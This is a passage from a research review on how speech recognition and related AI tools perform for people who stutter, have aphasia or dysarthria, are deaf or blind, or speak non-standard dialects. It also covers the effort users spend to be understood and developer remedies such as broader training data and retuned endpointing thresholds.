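| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |

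The decoder's design explains much of this. The CTC model, which is of the oldest kind, maps sound straight to text, so it tends to keep repeated words. Canary and Whisper, whose decoders predict likely words, tend to remove the repetition. NVIDIA trained its models mostly on the same recordings, so differences in training data can't be the whole explanation. Some errors count under both standards, as when Whisper transcribed "bully" as "bullet" in "you're you're you're a bully".

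Scoring transcripts against intended words or verbatim ones can change both the error gap between stuttered and fluent speech and how much progress there seems to be. Based on Sridhar and Wu's figures, the gap on intended words narrowed by 6.5 points, from 25.5 for Whisper-large-v2 to 19.0 for large-v3. On verbatim words it narrowed by only 1.7 points, from 20.1 to 18.4, partly because large-v3 is worse at keeping repeated words.

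Sridhar and Wu count that loss as a step backwards. They argue that a verbatim transcript gives people who stutter a say in how others see their speech. In the survey by Toyin and colleagues, however, people who stutter generally found intended transcripts more useful, while therapists preferred verbatim ones because they need to see where the stuttering occurs. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that developers of AI for disabled people seldom ask who gets to define the "correct" label.

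For voice commands and dictation, the intended words are clearly the better standard, since speakers would otherwise have to delete their own repetitions from an email. For therapy, a verbatim transcript is better. The choice is harder for captions and meeting records, which other people read, and there the preferences of people who stutter seem a better guide than a developer's default. A published word error rate for stuttered speech is hard to interpret unless the paper states which standard it used, and according to Toyin and colleagues, very few papers do so clearly.

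### Aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People with aphasia may know exactly what they want to say but need a long time to find the word. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper in April and May 2023 on 13,140 short recordings of interviews with people with and without aphasia. The speakers with aphasia averaged 12 words in 15.5 seconds, and the others 16 words in 7.8 seconds.

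To find invented text, the researchers ran each recording through Whisper twice, since invented text often changes between runs while transcripts of real speech should stay much the same. They then checked the suspicious transcripts by hand and found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true number may have been higher, because the method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs.

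In one recording, a speaker retelling a story said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue the father and the cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". An accurate first sentence makes an unflagged error like this more believable. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something Koenecke and colleagues classed as harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or a link to a website.

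Whisper invented text more often in recordings with a larger share of silence, which is typical of people with aphasia. During a pause, the decoder has little to base its output on except which words are likely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that Whisper uses this same decoder to judge whether anyone is speaking.

In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for others describing a picture. The worst transcripts contained long inventions or left out whole stretches of speech that Whisper had wrongly classed as silence. The researchers' own recogniser lowered the error rates to 24.5% and 12.0%, but the gap between the groups narrowed only from 13.4 percentage points to 12.5. Error rates tended to be higher for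 people with more severe aphasia.

Invented text is partly fixable. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper modified to time each word precisely. On the problem recordings from *Careless Whisper*, it produced no harmful inventions, though it got stuck in loops on 10 of them. The developers removed the loops by deleting any word it timed at less than a twentieth of a second.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. Every service's word error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. Rev AI did best, at 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for people without, and Microsoft did worst, at 17% and 9%. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups on age, education, background noise and other characteristics.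 But the transcripts date from October 2023, and at least Google has replaced its model since.

One choice in the set-up probably made the results better than they would be in everyday use. Microsoft's default mode stopped transcribing during long pauses, so the researchers switched to one that kept going. A customer who kept the default would have lost the rest of the sentence.

### Needing voice control and not being understood

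For many people who have difficulty using their hands, speaking is the easiest way to operate a phone or computer, and for some it is the only way. But conditions that make typing hard, such as cerebral palsy and ALS, can also weaken control of the speech muscles, making speech hard to recognise. Mei and colleagues describe a similar problem in aphasia, where the brain damage that disrupts speech frequently disrupts writing and typing too.

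Some people who depend on voice control may find that it works very well, including those who have lost the use of their hands but speak typically and those with mild dysarthria. The people worst served are those with severe speech difficulties and no good alternative. Someone who stutters but can type may get annoyed with an assistant that misunderstands them and stop using it, as many in the survey had, while someone with severe dysarthria who can't type may have to wait for a carer.

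The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* reports a 2025 survey of 1,735 US adults with and without disabilities, some of whom said that voice assistants had misunderstood them or failed after an update. Training a model on the speaker's own voice may help, but Tang and colleagues note that personalised methods often require extra work from disabled people, who have to supply the recordings.

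### Deaf speakers and readers of captions

People who grew up deaf may pronounce words differently because they could not learn the sounds by ear. Sridhar and Wu list deaf speech among the types of speech that recognisers handled badly in earlier research. The size of the gap in current systems is much less clear, partly because tests of technology for deaf people often examine captions of other people's speech rather than recognition of deaf people's own speech.

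In *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), ten deaf and hard-of-hearing adults took part in mock medical appointments with live captions from Google's speech recogniser. The captions of the masked "doctors" had a word error rate of 12.7% to 22.8%. The researchers did not score the patients' speech, so these figures do not measure the error rate for deaf speakers.

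After 26 of the 29 appointments, participants said they trusted the captions at least somewhat. That is understandable, since live captions with some mistakes are better than trying to lip-read someone in a mask. But a participant who couldn't hear the doctor also had no easy way to notice a wrong word.

*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), another report from the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, found that 24% of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used AI captions said a mistake had affected them negatively, compared with 4% of 315 users without disabilities. One caption user got the wrong date for a citizenship ceremony. Another said that captions are "horrible" at transcribing some of the synthetic voices used by people who can't speak.

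### Image descriptions and face checks

Many blind people photograph a letter or a tin and have AI read or describe it. In the same survey, 21% of the 290 blind and low-vision people who used such descriptions said that a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of users without disabilities. One person who used AI to read tax forms would have filed them with serious errors if a human had not checked. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication and got "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day."

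Hanuschock and Silverman asked people whether they had been harmed and did not count mistakes, so the 12-point difference is not an error gap like those measured for speech. Blind and low-vision people also used the tools far more often (51% at least daily, compared with 9% of sighted users), which gave them many more chances to encounter a serious error. Even if the software made exactly the same mistakes for everyone, it could still hurt blind people more, because sighted people can check its answers by looking.

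*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) also makes the point that such errors can be hard to check without sight. The user with the skin medication was lucky that the mistake was absurd. If the software had read "twice a day" as "four times a day", nothing would have sounded wrong. This difficulty may be one reason why 68% of disabled users rated the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of other users. Another possible reason is that regular users learn which tasks the software does well. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (sciencenews.dk) describes tests in which vision models did best on simple questions.

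A face check can fail at two points for someone with a facial difference, such as extensive scarring or a condition that affects the bones of the face. The software first has to find a face in the camera image, and it may fail if the eyes, nose and mouth are arranged unlike those in its training photographs. If it does find the face, surgery since the stored photograph was taken can push the similarity score below the threshold for a match. Following an error message's advice to improve the lighting won't solve either problem. The person also has no workaround equivalent to a caller spelling out a word that speech recognition got wrong.

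This explains how such rejections can happen, but not how often. An overall accuracy figure would be little help, because if one user in 200 has a facial difference, a system could reject all of them and still accept 99.5% of its users. A useful test would count their rejections separately, at the threshold the bank or government office uses.

### When disability and dialect combine

A person can both stutter and speak African American English, or have both dysarthria and a strong Scottish accent. In *Unheard in the Digital Age*, Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić (2026) argue that stuttering and dialect interact, so that a disfluency is much more likely to cause an error when the model has also never learned the pronunciation. This is plausible because each problem removes clues the software could have used to solve the other. But much of their evidence comes from studies of one problem at a time,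 including the 2020 comparison of Black and white speakers.

A direct test would need four groups. Suppose a recogniser has a word error rate (WER) of 5% for fluent speakers of the standard variety, 10% for fluent speakers of a dialect and 20% for speakers of the standard variety who stutter. If the two gaps add up, people who stutter and speak the dialect should have a WER of 25%. A measured rate of 35% would support the claim that the combination raises errors by more than the sum of the two gaps.

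The existing collections are poorly suited to such a test. Only 27 of the 437 people in Koenecke and colleagues' aphasia study were African American. The larger collection that Mei and colleagues used includes several dialects of English but does not systematically record which dialect each person speaks. The dysarthria benchmark has only four speakers with severe dysarthria, so splitting them by accent would leave almost nobody in each group.

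Without such data, even the people affected can't tell why the software fails. One respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey used captions for video calls with a grandmother who is nearly deaf. The software often failed to recognise the grandmother's speech, and the respondent did not know whether the cause was the grandmother's age or her strong southern accent.

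## What users do to be understood and what it costs them

Users who can't tell why the software failed have to guess what to change. Most people start by repeating themselves. If that doesn't work, they may slow down, speak up, choose easier words, put on a different accent, hand the phone to somebody else or give up. Word error rate (WER) measures how many words the software got wrong, but not what people did to avoid or correct those errors.

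### The communicative burden

People often mishear each other, but they usually share the work of sorting it out. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this work grounding, in which speaker and listener establish that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. They list eleven costs. The speaker bears the costs of planning and producing an utterance, and the listener bears the costs of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the other seven: starting a conversation, delays, poor timing, changing speakers, pointing at things, making mistakes and repairing them.

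Clark and Brennan expect people in a conversation to choose the technique that takes the least combined effort. In one of their examples, a man gives his address in pieces and the listener repeats each piece. When the listener repeats "forty-nine" as "forty-one", the man only has to say "nine" again. The listener did some of the work by repeating the number, which made the mistake easy to find and fix.

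When an automated phone line replies "Sorry, I didn't get that," the caller has to fix the misunderstanding alone. She has to guess which word the system missed, rephrase it and repeat everything. The company that runs the line doesn't bear this effort, so it has little reason to keep the combined effort of caller and system low unless annoyed callers take their business elsewhere.

People can also fail to share the work of understanding each other. The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, who studied accent discrimination in the United States, called the joint responsibility for being understood the communicative burden. She observed that listeners from the dominant group often refuse their part of it and expect a person with an accent to "carry the majority of the burden in the communicative act" (quoted in the personal essay *Who Carries the Weight*). The linguists Wood and Baese-Berk discuss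 how research on unfamiliar accents could shift the burden from language learners to their listeners, who often have more power.

The comparison with software is limited because Lippi-Green's listener chooses not to try harder, and a speech recogniser can't make that choice. The people who built, bought and set up the recogniser made the decisions. Whether they should bear more of the burden is a separate question from how much users bear now.

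### Nine kinds of cost

Clark and Brennan described conversations, where being understood mainly takes effort. People using a speech recogniser can also lose money or privacy, or fail to do what they were trying to do.

| Kind of cost | Example | When people pay it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts | Saying a command three times | After an error they notice |
| Time | Sitting through the menu again | After an error they notice |
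| Altered speech | Speaking slowly or in another accent | Often before any error |
| Attention | Monitoring one's own pronunciation | For as long as they are speaking |
| Checking | Rereading each dictated message | Even when the text is right |
| Money | Travelling to the surgery instead of phoning | When the free route fails |
| Lost privacy | Having a relative make the call | When they need help, or have to speak up in public |
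| Distress | Feeling angry or stupid | During the call and sometimes long after |
| Tasks given up | Going without the appointment | After repeated errors, or because they expect them |

One action can burden a user in several of these ways. A man on a bus who repeats the name of his medicine more loudly makes an extra attempt, changes how he speaks and lets other passengers hear what he takes. Asking his daughter to ring instead would save him some time but take up some of hers.

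Recognition errors may also burden other people, who haven't agreed to bear them. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), 30 African Americans recorded their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. One participant's message came out meaning the opposite of what they intended, which wasted a lot of the recipient's time. Another asked Siri to call someone and ended up in an awkward conversation with the wrong person.

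Checking takes a lot of effort because people have to do it even when nothing is wrong. If one dictated message in ten contains a silent failure, the sender has to read all ten to find it. A woman in her fifties in the diary study said she might as well have typed her message.

### How small gaps grow

A modest difference in WER can mean a large difference in the number of repeats. Suppose a command has six words and the system has to get all of them right. Suppose also that each word has the same chance *w* of coming out wrong, whatever happened to the other words or on earlier attempts. Then

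chance that an attempt succeeds = (1 − w)⁶

average number of attempts = 1 ÷ (1 − w)⁶

The second line follows from the first because something that works one time in four takes four tries on average.

| WER | Chance an attempt succeeds | Average attempts | Average repeats | Chance of failing three times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.5% | 1.36 | 0.36 | 2% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 1.88 | 0.88 | 10% |
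| 20% | 26.2% | 3.81 | 2.81 | 40% |

When the word error rate is four times as high, users have to repeat themselves nearly eight times as often. A phone line that hangs up after three failures cuts off about 2 in 100 callers at the lower error rate and 40 in 100 at the higher one. The gap widens with longer requests, and a twelve-word request takes an average of 1.9 attempts at the lower rate and 14.6 at the higher.

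Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rates on Fair-Speech are 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers, a gap of less than six percentage points. By the same calculation, white speakers would have to repeat themselves about 19 times over a hundred six-word commands, and Black speakers about 70 times.

These numbers are illustrative. Many assistants still respond correctly when they miss "the", so fewer than six words may matter. But even if only one word matters, raising the error rate from 5% to 20% means almost five times as many repeats.

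The assumption that errors are independent is wrong in two ways, which skew the formula's estimates in opposite directions. Errors tend to cluster within a command, which leaves more commands with no errors. In Alsayegh and Masood's tests of severe dysarthria, for example, more phrases were error-free than independent errors would produce. The formula therefore somewhat underestimates the chance that the first attempt succeeds.

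Repeating yourself may help when a passing lorry drowned out the first attempt, but a speaker's accent is there every time. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built software that detects words probably lost to noise and asks the speaker to repeat only those. Repetition ought to solve noise problems, yet the method cut word error rate by at most 24%, partly because they limited how often it could interrupt. They also point out that some errors, such as confusions between words that sound alike, persist even when the speaker repeats the words in clean conditions.

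In *Design Recommendations Based on Speech Analysis for Disability-Friendly Interfaces* (2023), participants tried to control a home by voice, and the system misrecognised 24% of what they said. One participant spoke a command and reworded it three times, failed every time and did not want to go on. If every attempt had carried an independent 24% chance of error, four failures in a row would have happened in about one of every 300 sets of four attempts. Another participant had no errors.

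Averages hide this kind of unevenness. Suppose a woman makes two requests equally often. One works 90% of the time, and the other, which contains a name the system gets wrong in her accent, works 10% of the time. The first takes 1.1 attempts on average and the second takes 10, so she needs about 5.6 attempts per request. Her average success rate of 50% would suggest only two. If the system can never recognise the name, repeating the second request won't work.

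Users often have to repeat a whole command when a virtual assistant mishears part of it. *User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems* (Nguyen, Renkens et al., 2021), a paper from Apple, noted that people correct each other by repeating just the misheard word but could not do this with virtual assistants. If each word of a six-word command has a 20% chance of being misheard, a user who repeats the whole command each time says about 23 words on average before it works. Repeating only the wrong words would reduce the average to 7.5.

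### What people do when it fails

The most detailed survey of how people respond is in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026). Between July 2023 and August 2025, the team recruited 494 people in four parts of the United States and kept the 215 who had the right dialect background and had answered nearly all the questions. The Atlanta group was mostly African American, the Gulf Coast group included Black and French Creole speakers, the Miami Beach group was Caribbean Hispanic and Black, and the Tucson group was mostly Native American. Participants could choose as many responses as they liked.

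| Response to a failure | Atlanta (86) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | All who had the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat it | 87.2% | 75.4% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Speak louder | – | 59.0% | 83.7% | 88.0% | 72.9% |
| Slow down | – | 68.9% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| Do the task by hand | – | 59.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Enunciate more | – | 47.5% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 66.7% |
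| Change the words | – | 54.1% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| Stop using it | 47.7% | 36.1% | 55.8% | 80.0% | 49.8% |
| Imitate the assistant | 16.3% | 26.2% | 46.5% | 28.0% | 26.5% |
| Ask another person | 10.5% | 21.3% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 21.9% |

The Atlanta questionnaire, an earlier version, had a single option for changing how one speaks or code-switching, and 58.1% chose it. Code-switching means changing from one's usual dialect or accent to another, here so that a machine will understand. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri when they wanted an immediate result.

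Liang and Wassink treat the 49.8% who stop as people who abandoned the technology, but the questionnaire doesn't quite support that. It asked how people deal with problems, and someone could choose "I just stop using it" to mean that they put the phone down and type. Everyone in the sample also said they used voice technology regularly, so at least some of the 107 people who chose this option must have stopped only for the moment, or given up on one device and kept using others.

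The sample has other limits. People who answer a flyer about voice recognition and dialect may well have more complaints than their neighbours. Requiring regular use has the opposite effect, because it excludes anyone who quit completely. The 80% in Tucson is 20 people, whom the researchers found through a Yaqui cultural centre and a university's Native American student centre. Most speakers of mainstream American English have probably repeated themselves to a phone too, and without a comparison group the survey can't show how much less often they have to. Its percentages are better evidence of the kinds of burden people in these communities bear than of how common each kind is.

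Of the 212 participants who answered, 75.5% said they would give voice samples to improve recognition, 17.9% said they might, and 6.6% refused. Recording samples takes time and means giving a company or university recordings of one's voice, so it adds to the burden even when people volunteer. An Atlanta participant who felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" by the errors was open to helping but wanted to be paid.

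Of 207 respondents, 63.3% said they would pay for a product that recognised diverse dialects better. The most common choice among them was a one-time payment (26.1% of all respondents), and 10.6% would pay more than $20 a month. The question described the product as one that "helps in undoing bias", which makes it awkward to say no, and people often say they would pay for things they later don't buy. The option for refusing also combined unwillingness to pay with the view that the respondent should be paid instead. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people care about the problem than that they would buy the product. If they did buy it, speakers of these dialects would be paying extra for accuracy that others get as standard.

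### Speaking for a machine

Users also adapt to prevent errors. In the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, 28 of the 30 participants (93%) said they changed how they spoke so that voice technology would understand them. Researchers often cite this number, but it does not apply to African Americans in general. Mengesha and colleagues chose the 30 from a screening survey of 1,865 people, and only people who had experienced errors and believed their way of speaking caused them could qualify. People who believe this are likely to try speaking differently.

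Recordings of speech don't rely on people's memory of what they do. *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024) compared how people made similar requests to three imagined listeners: a voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger. There were 19 speakers, according to the journal's publisher, AIP Publishing, all Black or African American adults who had had trouble with voice technology. They spoke more slowly and with less variation in pitch to the assistant than to either imagined human, even though nothing had gone wrong.

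People who adapt in advance make an extra effort on every request, including those the system would have understood anyway. If a woman makes 30 requests a day and would have had trouble with three, she slows down for all 30.

People adjusted their speech by about the same amount whether they reported frequent errors or fewer. The adjustment might therefore come from a general idea of how to talk to machines rather than from experience. Cohn gives a reason for caution in the Across Acoustics podcast episode *Why don't speech recognition systems understand African American English?* Most of the participants said technology misunderstood them most or all of the time, and with so little variation, the study would have had trouble detecting a link between errors and adjustment. She also says that earlier research, mainly on mainstream varieties such as California English, found that people spoke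 more slowly and sometimes more flatly to devices. The new study included no speakers of those varieties, so it can't show that African Americans adjust more than other people do.

### Whether adapting works

Slowing down and flattening the pitch don't obviously address the vowels, dropped consonants and grammar behind many errors on African American English (AAE). A speaker can say "she working" slowly and the decoder may still transcribe it as something else. Choosing different words also has limits, since the racial gap in error rates in 2020 was just as large when speakers said identical phrases.

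In *Comparing perception of L1 and L2 English by human listeners and machines*, Vonessen, Aoki and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether adapting speech makes it easier to understand. Native English speakers and bilingual speakers whose first language was Mandarin said short sentences to what appeared to be a human or a device, then repeated them after it seemed to have understood or misunderstood. Human listeners and a speech recogniser both transcribed the speech. Speech aimed at a device was no easier to transcribe overall than speech aimed at a person. When speakers corrected a word's final consonant, human listeners understood the word better, but the recogniser did not.

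That evidence covers one recogniser and two groups of speakers, so it doesn't prove that adapting is useless, but it does suggest that people repair their speech in ways that have worked on other people. Even with human listeners, the usual advice to slow down is less certain than it seems. Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* that speakers often do this for people who are hard of hearing or new to the language, though it remains unclear whether it makes the speech easier to understand.

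Some adaptations clearly help some people. Speaking up should help someone whose voice is so quiet that the software discards it as silence. Several people in both American studies said they got better results when they dropped their dialect. One Gulf Coast participant in Liang and Wassink's survey spoke slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, and said it worked but felt awkward. Slowing down can also make the software cut the speaker off if it lengthens the gaps between words.

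Code-switching seems the most promising of these methods for dialect speakers, but only people who speak a second variety can use it. Many people learn one at school or work, but someone who has always lived among people who talk the same way may not have. Few speakers can deliberately undo a vowel shift they have never noticed. People who learned English as adults are usually already speaking as close to the standard as they can. Switching still takes mental effort for those who can do it. Liang and Wassink point to research in which people with two dialects had to suppress one to use the other. A Tucson participant reported thinking much more about speaking than in daily life.

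Many people with speech disabilities can't follow any of this advice. Dysarthria weakens the control needed to enunciate, so many people who have it can't speak clearly on request. People who stammer can't choose not to block. Speaking louder and more precisely is also tiring. Even in Liang and Wassink's sample, selected for dialect rather than disability, 36.7% said that speaking clearly enough took too much physical effort.

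The people with the highest error rates are often the least able to lower them. A fluent speaker with a mild accent can repeat a command once and be understood, but a man with severe dysarthria may sound much the same on his fourth attempt as on his first, and he will be more tired.

### Distress and blame

The emotional effects are easy to underestimate because a single error is usually trivial. In the diary study, 23 of the 30 participants felt frustrated when errors occurred, 15 felt angry and 10 felt anxious. Changing how they spoke bothered 20 of them, and five felt self-conscious about it. When asked whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, 15 of the 28 who answered agreed and nine disagreed.

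These people had agreed to pay attention to their bad experiences for two weeks, and there was no group of white diarists to compare them with. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) reports an experiment that does allow a comparison. A microaggression is a small, everyday slight against someone's group, whether or not anyone meant it. In the experiment, 54 Black and 54 white people, all frequent users of voice technology, talked over Zoom to what they thought was a new assistant, but a researcher was playing scripted replies. Half of each group, chosen at random, got errors in five of the 14 replies (35.7%), and the other half got an error in one (7.1%). Because the errors were scripted, they didn't depend on how people spoke. Everyone in the high-error group, for example, would hear Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's.

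Black participants who got more errors were more self-conscious than those who got fewer. They also had lower self-esteem and less positive moods, and they rated the assistant lower (4.46 on average, compared with 5.30). White participants showed little difference on most measures. Those who got more errors also had lower self-esteem, though the gap was smaller, and they rated the assistant slightly higher (5.06 compared with 4.77), a difference that could easily be chance.

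Everyone in the high-error group heard the same mistakes, so the different reactions can't come from different numbers of errors. The same error can distress some people more than others. Outside the experiment, Black speakers also tend to get more errors, so the gap in distress is probably larger than you would expect from the gap in word error rate. Some of the gap in distress might remain even if error rates were equal.

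Wenzel's explanation, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*, is that miscommunication and everyday racism build up, so that one more misunderstanding hurts more. That fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment measured feelings straight after one short session and didn't check whether participants believed the assistant was real. Its high error rate is also a poor guide to normal use, because Wenzel and colleagues based it on Koenecke's 35% word error rate for Black speakers, and a wrong word doesn't always make a request fail. In a follow-up, *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024), Wenzel and a colleague interviewed 16 people who had experienced problems with voice assistants and identified six kinds of possible harm, including emotional harm and harm to cultural identity.

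Many people in Liang and Wassink's interviews blamed themselves for failures they knew were not their fault. A Navajo speaker in Tucson felt that voice technology was not made for people like them, yet always wondered "what am I doing wrong" when it failed. An Atlanta participant wrote of feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". The Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame and were the most likely to accept the failures and keep going.

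Liang and Wassink don't count how many people felt this way. In the diary study, only five of 30 participants blamed errors on how they had spoken or misspoken, and most blamed the technology. Self-blame may be a minority reaction, but a caller who thinks the fault is hers has little reason to complain, and the company may never learn that anything went wrong. A system's wording can encourage self-blame. "I didn't understand what you said", one of the scripted replies in Wenzel's experiment, leaves it unclear whether the microphone, the software or the speaker caused the error.

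### Two hard cases

A woman who speaks African American English at home might switch to a mainstream accent for her phone so well that it never mishears her. The log would show no errors. Under a strict reading of the definition, her burden of adapting would be zero because no perception failure occurred, even though she does the work of code-switching every time she uses the phone.

The definition should therefore include the effort people make to prevent a failure they have good reason to expect. Everyone adjusts to their listener, and most people probably speak a little more carefully to a machine, so the definition needs a baseline. A reasonable one is how a user would talk to a human stranger, which is one of the comparisons Cohn and Mengesha made. Any effort beyond that is part of the burden. The burden is equal if speakers of the mainstream variety make the same extra effort, and unequal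 if only speakers of other varieties have to change their accents.

She may also no longer need to change how she speaks. Recognition of Black speakers has improved so much since 2020 that her phone might understand her well in her own accent. Her effort would still be real, but it would come from her experience with older systems, and further improvements to the recogniser wouldn't help her unless she found out that she could stop. None of these studies asked people to try their natural speech again to see whether it worked.

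A man who quits voice control after repeated failures makes no more attempts, doesn't alter his speech and feels no daily frustration. If burden were measured by counting repeated commands, it would appear to drop when he quit. The system's average accuracy might even rise, because he would no longer appear in the logs. Quitting can also be permanent. Liang and Wassink cite a 2022 study in which about 76% of those who found voice assistants too much trouble or worry said they would never return to them.

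How much a user loses by quitting a voice system depends on what he can do instead. If he used voice control to play music and now taps the screen, he loses a few seconds. If he can't use his hands, he may have to wait for a carer every time he wants the lights off, which makes him less independent and takes up the carer's time as well as his own. If the system answers the phone at his doctor's surgery, he may go without an appointment. The burden of quitting is the difference between his best remaining option and what he would have had if the system had understood him. Two people who both say "I just stop using it" can therefore have lost very different amounts.

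## Changing the system to fit the user

The people who build and run a speech recogniser can change it, whereas users can only change how they speak. Most changes to the recogniser require a lot of recorded speech, which usually has to come from people the software already serves badly.

| Approach | What changes | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Broader training data | Developers train the recogniser on many people's atypical speech | Nothing, if enough people with similar speech have recorded theirs |
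| Retuning | Engineers adjust a few settings of a finished system | Find the setting, if it is optional, and wait longer for replies |
| Personal model | The recogniser learns from one speaker | Record for hours, and perhaps again if their speech changes |
| Voice conversion | Software repeats the user's words in a voice that others understand more easily | Check the output, and accept that people hear a different voice |

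### Recordings from many speakers

For 15 years, the largest public English dataset suited to training and testing speech recognisers on dysarthria held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of five for people without dysarthria but by a factor of three for people with it. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) partly attribute this difference to the shortage of data.

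The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, aims to fill that gap. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft support it and use its recordings. It started in 2023 with people who have Parkinson's disease and later added people with Down syndrome, ALS or cerebral palsy and people who have had a stroke. Contributors read out commands for a digital assistant and sentences from old novels, and answer questions such as how they would spend a rainy day. The current release has 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people, and about 65 organisations use it, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*.

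Zheng and colleagues ran a contest in which 22 teams built speech recognisers with an early part of the collection. On new speakers reading new sentences, the winner had a word error rate (WER) of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for an unmodified Whisper-large-v2. About three quarters of the training speech came from people with Parkinson's, yet people with ALS gained at least as much. With the five best systems, average WER fell from 16.9% to 7.4% for ALS and from 17.1% to 10.1% for Parkinson's. The scoring was generous because it compared each transcript with both a verbatim version and one without disfluencies and kept the better result.

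A second contest, in 2026, gives a better idea of who benefits. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, trained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of the project's speech. They then sorted 124 new speakers by how poorly Whisper-large-v3 transcribed their speech. The table gives character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words, on sentences not in the training data.

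| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Error rates fell most, in both absolute and relative terms, for the people whom recognisers had served worst. But nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether transcripts with the remaining errors are usable.

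A simpler approach is to describe the speaker to a model that accepts written instructions. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tried this with clinicians' ratings of features such as breathiness and imprecise consonants. Correct ratings worked no better than wrong ones for one fine-tuned model, and only slightly better for another in two conditions. A user would apparently gain little by explaining her diagnosis to such a model.

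The Speech Accessibility Project pays each contributor $180 in Amazon vouchers, in instalments of $60 after every 200 recordings, and a caregiver who helps can earn $90, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruiting notice for people who have had a stroke, estimates that the 600 recordings take about seven hours, so the pay is roughly $26 an hour. Someone who gets too tired to continue after 150 recordings earns nothing. People who find speaking exhausting are the most likely to stop early, and the collection most needs their recordings.

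Organisations that use the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings may develop commercial products with them. They must promise not to try to identify anyone, according to the project's *FAQ on using our data*. A contributor can withdraw, and organisations must then delete that person's recordings if the project's staff tell them to. Organisations send their proposals to the staff, so contributors do not choose which companies use their recordings.

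Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, who leads the Speech Accessibility Project, told IPM Newsroom in *U of I project aims to make voice technology more accessible* that he hopes a person with Down syndrome can pick up a smartphone or smart speaker "and it will just work". That user would hardly have to adapt, because other people had already recorded their speech. About 2,000 people had contributed by September 2025, and the project reports that Microsoft announced accuracy gains of 18% to 60% from their recordings. That range is hard to interpret without the underlying error rates.

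### Retuning a finished system

Developers can sometimes help a group of users without training a new recogniser. For *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter and collected recordings from 91, of whom 53 had also taken the survey. 41% of survey respondents said voice assistants often or always cut them off. One said this "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse".

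Apple's endpointing model continually estimates the probability that the speaker has finished, and the assistant stops listening once the estimate passes a threshold. Apple had set the threshold to cut off 3% of commands from the general population, but it cut off 23.8% of commands from the 41 people in the test group, who all had a moderate or severe stutter. Lea and colleagues used recordings from the other 50 people to raise the threshold, and tried three new settings on the test group.

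| Threshold tuned for | Commands cut off | Median wait after speaking |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

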